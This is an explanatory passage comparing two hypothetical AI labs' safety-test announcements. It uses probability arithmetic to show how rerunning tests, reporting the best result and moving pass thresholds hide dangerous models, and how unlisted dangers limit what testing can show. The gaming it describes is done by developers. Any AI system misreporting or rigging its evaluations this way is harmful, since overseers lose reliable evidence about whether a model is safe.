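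Birch may have run an equally good test once and reported the result honestly. In that case, 40 dangerous models and 720 safe ones would pass. Or it may have run the test three times, reported the best result and, in half the cases where all three runs looked bad, moved the threshold so that the model passed. Then about 149 dangerous models and nearly all 800 safe ones would pass. If a reader thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the probability that a model that passed is dangerous is 11%.

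So Alder's announcement lowers the probability from 20% to 2%, and Birch's lowers it to 11%. A reader can't tell whether Birch is just as honest as Alder, or whether its model is just as safe.

Removing Alder's precautions one at a time shows how much each helps. The probability of danger would be 2.7% without the outside laboratory, 4% without the internal critics, and 4.4% if Alder could run its tests three times and report only the best result. Its track record and the canceled release aren't part of the calculation, but they are much of the reader's reason for believing that its tests and critics work this well.

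A credible assessment may still not justify a release. In the earlier example, the public would accept a model only if the probability of danger was below 1%, so Alder's 2% is too high. Someone deciding whether to allow a small trial, where less harm is at stake, might accept a 5% chance of danger and so approve Alder's model but not Birch's.

Alder's figure also holds only if somebody thought of every important danger. Suppose 20 of the 200 dangerous models have a danger that nobody listed, so they pass every check. The probability of danger after Alder's announcement would then be 4.4%. Better testing for the listed dangers could never bring it below 2.7%, even if Alder reported every result honestly.
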